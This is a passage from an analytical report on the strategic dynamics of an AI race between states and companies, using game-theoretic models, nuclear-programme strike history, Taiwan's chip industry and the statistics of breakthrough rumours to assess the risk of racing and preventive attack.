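Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose that c is 10, that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and that each country stays cautious until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. A country that accelerates first has better odds only in the year before its rival responds. Apart from any profits along the way, this advantage is worth 10 percent of 16, or 1.6, while the extra danger subtracts 10. Caution is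 therefore stable, even though a single round would be a trap.

If AGI had a 70 percent chance of arriving that year, cheating would be worth 11.2 and the agreement would collapse. The "year" here represents the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore fail as AGI gets close, unless detection becomes faster. Higher profits from accelerating would also make the agreement harder to keep.

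### When the rival will go ahead anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later decision, when a country has to choose between deploying AGI and letting its rival deploy first. The system is worth V to whoever deploys it and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both countries suffer a loss of D. In the pure winner-take-all case, the payoffs are:

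- Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

Suppose that V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000. Deploying gives 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival deploy gives −200, so the country deploys even though it expects to lose 130. If D is 10,000, deploying gives −1,930 and letting the rival deploy gives −2,000, so deploying is still better by 70. The size of D doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever country deploys.

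A country in this position deploys whenever V is above I ÷ π, which is 12.5 here. Judged on its own, the deployment would be worthwhile only if V were above (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, or 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region by raising its upper limit. At D = 10,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 2,512.5.

Nuclear deterrence works differently from a race to build AGI. A country that does not strike first can usually expect peace to continue, so the harm a nuclear war would do is a reason only against striking. Holding back in an AGI race gives no protection from a rival's unsafe system.

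In RAND's model, c also cancels out once the rival accelerates. Accelerating then gives 60 − c and caution gives 44 − c, so accelerating is better by 16 whether c is 10 or 10,000.

Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. If nobody deploys when the country holds back, waiting is worth 0 instead of −200, and deploying, at −130, is the worse choice. In RAND's model, too, the prospect of a large enough disaster can deter a country that thinks its rival might hold back. Tan takes the extreme case in which the rival will not, on the grounds that the race is already under way. That assumption may fit the last weeks before a rival's launch, but it seems too strong for the autumn of 2026, when the leading American companies were asking for limits that would bind all of them.

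The disaster term matters again if a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but it then gives the country a reason to go faster. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. With D at 1,000, the expected loss from disaster is 300 if the rival deploys and 200 if the country does. Tan calls the difference of 100 a "saviour premium", and sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, but at least one of them is wrong.

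Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would not slow the race and might speed it up. This follows if the accident only makes people expect a larger D. But the accident might also convince each side that the other is now frightened enough to stop, and then D would no longer cancel out.

### When one developer's restraint lowers the risk

Both RAND and Tan assume that once one country accelerates, a rival that joins in adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, and relaxing it makes a large difference. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 20 if one accelerates and by 40 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country now gets 60 − 40 = 20 by accelerating too and 44 − 20 = 24 by being cautious. Caution is better whatever the rival does, so the race never starts.

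*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every company's speed adds to a shared danger. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A head start improves a company's chance of winning a prize without guaranteeing it. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

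| Scenario | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pace for all, chosen to maximise joint payoff | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Race with a head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49 percent |
| Race | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Race with a head start worth twice as much | 15 months | 81 percent |

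So a prize can make a race much more dangerous without being strictly winner-take-all. In the model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard enough. (When the hazard is small, it roughly equals the probability of a catastrophe.) Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing company requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from the value of getting the benefits sooner, 0.5 from the company counting only its own third of the danger, and 7.5 from its fear of losing the prize.

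These figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The fear of losing therefore had to account for whatever the other two factors could not. Its share of the extra risk also depends on the order in which Gan removes the factors, and is about 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed last.

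In the model, companies would also partly offset a safety rule that didn't limit their speed. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, still far above the 6 percent under a common pace. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals would slow down less than it did.

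Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a large enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both companies risk disaster whenever the leader is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the leader pauses, safety research catches up and the danger falls for both.

The outcome depends on how fast the danger grows:

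- If it is low, the companies race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research lasts.
- At a middling level, racing and pacing are both stable, so expectations decide which one happens.
- If it is high, endless racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 on the paper's scale. If it never slows down, it gets 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both companies would do better if both slowed down.

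This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference, because here the leader can reduce the risk by holding back. The disagreement is about whether stopping helps. Tan seems closer to the truth for a country whose rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. Fudenberg and Koh seem closer for a company that is months ahead, since much of the danger comes from its own work. But the companies in their model care only about their future profits, so even a pace that suited both companies might be too fast for everyone else.

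### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about rivals makes a disaster more likely in its model, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The two results are compatible because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot make an agreement. They can learn only how close the race is, and a leader that discovers it is barely ahead cuts safety.

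Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can respond to what they see their rivals do. If a company can keep a new model secret for a year, it can break an agreement and gain a year's lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, restraint therefore lasts only if companies reveal new models soon enough after building them. This delay matters in practice because AI companies use their new models internally before releasing them.

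Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change as a rival gets closer to AGI. While the rival is clearly years away, reliable monitoring removes the fear of sudden defeat and lets a country take its time. Once monitoring shows that the rival is nearly finished, the country that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Sharing the prize would reduce this temptation.

Publishing research has a different effect from publishing test scores. In Gan's model, if every company released its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and leave some research out, and what they did publish would also help foreign competitors.

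Rivals therefore benefit from knowing that the other side is keeping an agreement, but if they have no agreement, knowing exactly who is ahead can do harm. It would be hard to confirm compliance without also revealing progress, since an inspector who checks whether a laboratory has slowed down will probably learn how far it has got.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

RAND's model also assumes that both countries fear disaster equally. Suppose instead that one rates the harm from a disaster at 10 and the other at 20, with A, B and x as before. The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. This is enough to start a race, because the more worried country knows it and does better by accelerating too, with a payoff of 40 rather than 24.

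In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the two states can also have unequal capabilities. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

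| Winner's advantage | Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 82 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 68 percent | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Even in a winner-take-all race, a self-interested state should join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the state should pause only if it believes its rival will too. Above 8.9, it should pause whatever the rival does. A government that considered the death of its whole population hundreds of times worse than defeat would be far above both thresholds.

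A mutual pause between unequal states is harder to reach but easier to rely on. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. In the winner-take-all case in the table's first row, the trailing state then pauses only if C is above about 3.1, because racing gives it a chance to catch up. Above that level, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. When C is between about 2.9 and 3.1, the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

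These results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk. If it were 5 percent, the lowest threshold for two equal states in a winner-take-all race would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The model also understates the drawbacks of pausing. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely and neither loses anything by waiting, but a real moratorium might last for decades and postpone the medical and economic benefits as well as the danger. The model also assumes that the race ends when the first state finishes, although a careless loser might go on to build an uncontrolled system.

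In practice, whether governments race depends on how bad they think a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that their estimates are rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the new AI safety institutes. This is some evidence of concern, but signing a declaration is much easier for a government than giving up a race. In late 2026 the signs from the two most important governments were mixed. The *Qiushi* essay warned of the risk, while Trump dismissed such warnings.

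Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes the prize would be decisive should also expect the potential harm to be large. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to stay ahead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. In RAND's model, their argument means that A cannot become enormous while c stays small.

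For this reason they call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In RAND's example with c = 20, a state had to be 80 percent sure that its rival would hold back. The thresholds differ only because the payoffs do, and both sets of payoffs are invented. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't show how much trust states would need to avoid it.

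Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. A Chinese project would lead to either Chinese dominance or a loss of control, which the United States regards as equally catastrophic, so it accepts the 10 percent risk. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, however, the United States would have reason to stop if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent.

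In the formal models, a country that is behind can only go faster or hold back. If it could also destroy the leader's data centres, the leader would have less reason to cut safety to gain a few months, since a bigger lead might provoke an attack.

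## Why a state might attack to stop a rival's lead

Premise 4 is that a state that expects to be overtaken has reason to attack first. Such an attack would be preventive, because the danger it addresses lies in the future. Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967 would instead count as pre-emptive if, as Israel said, Egypt was about to attack.

A government can pull back its troops to calm an enemy that fears an imminent attack, but calming an enemy that fears its growth is much harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the two. For example, Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, discusses a "pre-emptive war" to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, though this would be a preventive war by the definitions used here.

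Mueller thinks an AI race would cause a war only if two things happened. The race would have to give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence would have to fail, so that they decided force was a good idea despite the risks. He points out that most discussion of AI and stability concentrates on the motive.

### Why the rivals might not reach a deal

War is wasteful, so there should normally be some bargain both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states quarrel over something worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with an even split.

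In 1995 Fearon asked why rational states fight. As Delaney explains, he gave two main reasons. One is that states hide their strength and resolve from each other, which matters a great deal for rumours of a breakthrough. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot give up enough now to make up for what the other side will lose later.

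Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war would get all of it from then on. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 10 percent after the first period. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole 1 in the first period. After that, the rising state only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8, so the declining state fights.

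Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If war reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 too, an even split in every period would give each side 5, compared with 4.9 from war. But after the first period the rising state could cut its rival's share from 0.5 to about 0.09 per period, and the rival would have to accept. The rising state may intend to keep the even split, but nothing forces it to.

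The table shows what happens if war is more expensive or the shift is smaller.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Its odds after the first period | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 percent | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 percent | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 45 percent | 4.9 | 4.95 |

In the second row, the declining state has nothing to gain from a war at any time, so it accepts whatever it can get. With these odds, fighting isn't worthwhile if the damage from it exceeds 4, or two-fifths of everything at stake. In a quarrel over trade or influence, a nuclear war would do far more damage than that. The comparison is less clear for a government that thinks its own survival is at stake.

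In the third row, the shift is small enough for the rising state to compensate its rival in advance. Speed matters as well as size. If the declining state's odds fell by 5 percentage points each period until they reached 10 percent, it would end up just as weak as in the first row, but it would not have to fight in any period. The rising state could compensate it for each small step as it came, though it would have to hand over almost all of the first period's value. So, on this theory, a lead in AI that took decades to affect the balance of power would be much less dangerous than one that took months.

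In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. In each of two stages, one player, as the rising power, made an offer, and the other, as the declining power, either accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the odds of winning a fight shifted towards the rising power. Wars were less common when the shift was smaller, when the rising power could commit itself, and when the players could communicate or played repeatedly. High fighting costs almost eliminated war, but only if the rising power's first offer was large enough. Laboratory players risk much less than governments do, but it is reassuring that they responded to roughly the same things as the states in the model.

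### Why AI might make promises worth less

States often keep treaties because other countries may stop trading with them or end military cooperation if they don't. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to worry about this, so nothing it promised beforehand would bind it. Its rivals therefore fear this lack of constraint rather than superintelligence itself. If the leader could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, its rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

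Even a state that could crush its rival might decide not to. In an earlier article, Delaney notes that in a confrontation the leader could lose some of its own growth and the gains from trade, and that any nuclear weapons the rival had left would still threaten the leader's cities. But the rival's independence would depend on the leader seeing things that way, and a new government in the leading state might not.

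Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent and expected most governments to be just as sceptical. Another thought superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses emerging gradually. Fearon's own doubts about AI fit his theory of war. If nuclear weapons still protect a country from conquest whatever AI its rival has, its ability to defend itself never collapses, so it has no need to fight early to preserve that ability.

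A promise may also help prevent war even if the declining state is not certain it will be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that making adversaries more confident that the United States would not trample them might be enough to stop a preventive war. In the worked example, suppose the rising state gives the declining state everything in the first period and promises an even split afterwards. The declining state has to be about 84 percent sure that the promise will hold if war costs 0.1, but only about 44 percent sure if war costs 2. Because nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, they make promises easier to accept as well as making war less attractive.

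### When leaders would be most tempted

The most detailed study of preventive attack in an AI race is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the later version:

1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
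2. How well the available preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The first and third variables correspond to the fall in odds and the cost of war in the worked example. The example holds the other two fixed by assuming that victory always stops the shift and that a stronger rival always exploits its strength. In reality, a government might expect an attack to delay the shift by only a few months. It might also think its rival would be tolerable as the dominant power. Britain, for example, did not go to war to stop the United States from overtaking it.

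The RAND study finds the risk highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack, even though informing them seems obviously right. Weisiger argues, conversely, that if policymakers come to share his view that first-mover advantages are modest, they will have less reason to hurry or keep secrets.

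Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions but refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war, so the second finding also covers attacks that stop short of war.

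A state with a monopoly on AGI may be more likely to attack than a state that is behind, even though the state about to be dominated should be more desperate. Before anyone has AGI, a state that is behind would have to risk war over a forecast, whereas a monopolist would have the system in its own data centres and could see what it was about to lose.

A monopolist would also have a better chance of winning. Suppose, in the worked example, that its odds are 90 percent now but will fall to 50 percent when its rival gets AGI. If war costs 5, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, while waiting is still worth at most 1. The weaker state did not fight at the same cost because its odds were only even. The monopolist would fight unless war cost it more than 8. War might also cost it less if AGI helped it disable its rival's defences or hide its part in an attack.

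A state with a monopoly on AGI needs to attack only if it expects its rival to catch up. In a full intelligence explosion its lead would keep growing, so it could wait. The temptation to attack is strongest in an intermediate case, where AGI is very valuable but the rival is likely to get it soon. If the rival is only three months behind, however, the state has just three months to recognise its advantage, plan an attack and persuade its leaders to order it.

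*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the think tank CNAS, divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase, and an attack to preserve one in the third. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody knows exactly when AGI arrives. It recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The recommendation is not American policy, but it shows that preventive action is no longer only theoretical.

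### What attacks on nuclear programmes suggest

No state has gone to war over AI, so the best available evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Governments have considered attacking a rival's programme several times before it produced a bomb.

| Target | What happened | Main means of retaliation | What an attack had to destroy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, late 1940s | The United States did not attack | An army that could have overrun much of western Europe | A large, secret programme |
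| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and rejected it | A huge army and a treaty with the Soviet Union | Several sites, perhaps not all known |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel attacked | Limited, because Iraq was at war with Iran | One reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel attacked | Missiles, but a much weaker army | One reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and then the United States attacked | Missiles and weakened allied militias | Several sites, one deep under a mountain |

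In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's nuclear programme, but he was not interested. The following year, a State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

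In 1981, Israel saw a much larger shift coming. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought an Iraqi bomb could destroy the country. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the Osirak reactor near Baghdad once it was running might spread radioactive material over the city. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in a single raid that June.

In 2007 President Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor, partly because American intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the reactor that September and did not publicly admit doing so until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate.

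The war of June 2025 was much larger. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites and killed commanders and scientists, and American bombers then hit three nuclear sites, including the one under the mountain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire began after 12 days. Israel called its first strikes pre-emptive, but they were closer to preventive, since Iran did not yet have a bomb. During the previous year, Israel had weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, so it could expect to lose less by attacking.

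The cases fit the four RAND variables fairly well. Israel attacked when it expected a large shift in power, knew where the important targets were, and thought it could bear the retaliation. The United States held back when it expected a smaller shift or a much larger war. These factors usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which mattered most, but the North Korean case helps separate them. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon. American officials knew where it was and thought they could destroy it, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in and around Seoul, so the United States negotiated instead.

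The cases also give some support to the RAND finding about monopolies. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so each of its attacks helped it remain the only nuclear power in its region. But the United States had a worldwide monopoly in the late 1940s and did not fight to keep it. A monopoly may make an attack more tempting, but it is not enough to cause one.

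The results of the attacks were mixed. After 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. A government thinking of bombing a rival's data centres would have to expect the rival to rebuild them, probably in places that were harder to find.

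An American attack on Chinese AI, or a Chinese attack on American AI, would look much more like the attacks that governments rejected than the ones they carried out. In 1964 the United States was unwilling to attack China even before it had nuclear weapons, and China now has hundreds. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion. In 1962, however, the United States could photograph the Soviet missiles, and even then it chose a naval blockade over an air strike.

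AI development also has no equivalent to the fuelling of a reactor, after which an attack becomes much harder. Delaney notes that a leading state could add computing power gradually, without ever taking a step that was clearly worth going to war over. A worried government may therefore wait until it is too late, or act early because it cannot tell how long it can safely wait.

The most likely preventive attack is therefore probably much smaller than a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats alongside missile strikes. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because the harm to the attacker is so clear. Smaller attacks may seem to carry little harm for the attacker or be easy to hide, but a small war can grow into a large one. This risk of escalation is also the main problem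 with Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to make threats of sabotage a standing policy.

### Taiwan

An AI race could also make war more likely by worsening an existing dispute. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but leaves it unclear whether American troops would defend the island. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there will turn into a war.

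American rules stop Taiwanese factories from making the best AI chips for Chinese companies, but American developers depend heavily on those factories. A blockade that stopped production would therefore do more damage to American AI than to Chinese AI. Suppose the United States has five times China's computing capacity, American capacity doubles every year, and China's grows by 50 percent a year using its own chips. After three years, the American lead would be about 12 to 1. If a blockade stopped American growth, the lead would be about 1.5 to 1. These growth rates are invented, and the United States would still get some chips from factories elsewhere, but the example shows why a Chinese government worried about the long run might see an advantage in a blockade.

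However, a blockade would work slowly. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and an intelligence explosion driven by software could run on those. If China thought the United States was a few months from a decisive advantage, attacking Taiwan would do little to prevent it. A blockade makes more sense if leaders expect the race to last for years, but China would then also have the most time to catch up peacefully.

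Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer, and Japan's leaders expected their country to grow weaker each month as its reserves ran down. American restrictions on chips could make China's leaders feel similarly desperate. But Japan's navy could not operate without oil, whereas China's economy and armed forces can run without the newest AI chips, and Chinese companies make their own less efficient ones. China also buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, which gives it a reason to keep Taiwan's factories running.

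Efforts to reduce the danger could give China a reason to act sooner. If chip production moves to the United States, American AI will depend less on Taiwan and a blockade will do it less harm, which should eventually make Taiwan less important to the AI race. Until then, a Chinese government that saw Taiwan's chip factories as its best means of slowing American AI would know that it was losing this option.

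War over Taiwan could also start for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Mueller expects that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney thinks that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. A government that would never start a war to stop its rival's AI programme might still bomb it during a war already under way.

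## How a rumour of a breakthrough could be enough

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about its rival, so a false belief can lead it to attack just as a true one can. Under premise 5, such mistakes are especially likely in AI because outsiders can see so little of a rival's progress. A breakthrough rumour is an unconfirmed report that a rival has reached, or is about to reach, a decisive AI capability. It might come from a spy, a newspaper or the rival's own publicity.

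In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes between what AI can do (strategic reality) and what leaders think it can do (strategic perception). He also lists four things enthusiasts have promised from AGI: offensive power no other state could resist, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A government could fear any of these before anyone had shown it was possible.

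### War over a programme that may not exist

In the earlier examples of the commitment problem, both states knew how power was going to shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop that assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, and that the state may be able to hide this decision. If rivals can see it perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from arming. If they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the state has no secret programme.

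A much simpler game than theirs shows why. A suspicious state loses 100 if its rival completes a secret programme. It loses 30 if it attacks, but an attack always destroys the programme if there is one.

| Suspicious state's choice | Loss if the programme exists | Loss if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

The suspicious state should attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 30 percent. The rival spends 50 on a programme and gains 100 if it gets to finish it.

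Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the suspicious state never attacked, the rival would always build, but if the rival always built, the suspicious state would always attack, and building would then be a waste of money. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The rival builds 30 percent of the time and the suspicious state attacks 50 percent of the time, so 70 percent of attacks hit a rival that has built nothing.

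If an attack cost only 10, the rival would build 10 percent of the time, but nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes. This is a worry with AI, because a cyberattack on a data centre may seem to cost much less than an air raid. The rival would never build if its actions were perfectly visible, and nobody would attack.

AI companies build data centres in the open, and rival governments tolerate them because they have ordinary commercial uses. But a breakthrough that might shift the balance of power would happen inside the data centres, out of view. Since private companies do most of the work, their own government might not know about it, so a sincere official denial could still be false.

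### What a second report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival has made a breakthrough. It then receives a report of a kind that would appear 80 percent of the time if the breakthrough were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. (All these figures are invented.)

In 1,000 situations like this, the breakthrough is real in 20, and 16 of those produce a report. There is no breakthrough in the other 980, but 98 of those produce a report too. So only 16 of the 114 reports are true, and the government should now think the chance of a breakthrough is 14 percent. The chance is this low even with a fairly good source because real breakthroughs are so rare that false reports outnumber true ones.

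A second report, from an independent source of the same quality, would raise the chance to 57 percent. The threshold in the game above is 30 percent, so the government would wait after the first report and attack after the second.

But the second report may only repeat the first. An allied intelligence service may have talked to the same informant, or a newspaper may have quoted an official who had read the original report. If the second report would have appeared whether or not the breakthrough was real, the chance of a breakthrough is still 14 percent. A government that mistakes the repetition for confirmation will put the chance at 57 percent and attack when its evidence only justifies waiting. If it makes the same mistake again, it will put the chance at 91 percent.

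Three possible rules for when to attack would work out as follows in the 1,000 situations:

| Rule | Real breakthroughs missed, out of 20 | Attacks on a false report, out of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack after one report | 4 | 98 |
| Attack after two independent reports | 7 | 10 |
| Attack after two reports, when the second always echoes the first | 4 | 98 |

Under the third rule, officials would think they were being careful and would make exactly as many mistaken attacks as under the first.

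Real reports often fall between an echo and an independent source. Suppose a second agency has its own informant but has also read the first agency's report, and would confirm a true report 90 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent. Its confirmation should raise the chance that the report is true only from 14 to 20 percent. If instead an independent source as good as the first looked and found nothing, the chance should fall from 14 to 3.5 percent. Asking where a report came from is therefore more useful than counting the people who repeat it.

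The government's starting belief matters just as much. If it began at 10 percent, a single report would raise it to 47 percent, and any starting belief above about 5 percent would pass the threshold after one report. The same rumour therefore becomes more dangerous as AI improves and a breakthrough seems more plausible. The threshold also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. If an attack had only an even chance of destroying the programme, the government should not attack unless its belief reached 60 percent, and even two independent reports would leave it just short.

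### What outsiders can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how each kind of error might happen. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In a missed breakthrough, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks both errors are likely because the easiest things to watch are unreliable guides to progress.

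| What outsiders can observe | What it tells them | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Who controls the chips and what they are running |
| Data centres and electricity use | The size of a site and how busy it is | Whether it is training a new model or serving customers |
| Hiring and publications | Which subjects interest a laboratory | What its researchers have found and not published |
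| Released models | The least that a developer can do | How much better its internal models are |

Even chips are harder to count than they seem. Brundage notes that a country can run a data centre in another country, and cites a news report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round American limits on chips. Algorithms are even harder to track. Arnold gives the example of R1, which DeepSeek built with much less infrastructure than American developers were using. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

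AI could also remove some of the signs that spies have relied on. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that major scientific advances used to need many people and a lot of money, which made them partly visible. If AI can do the research, a discovery that changes the military balance might happen in a small data centre, where a rival would have almost no chance of seeing it. They add that AI might also make other secrets harder to keep, by working them out from unprotected information. British intelligence, for instance, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but a capable enough AI system could find such a method without stealing anything.

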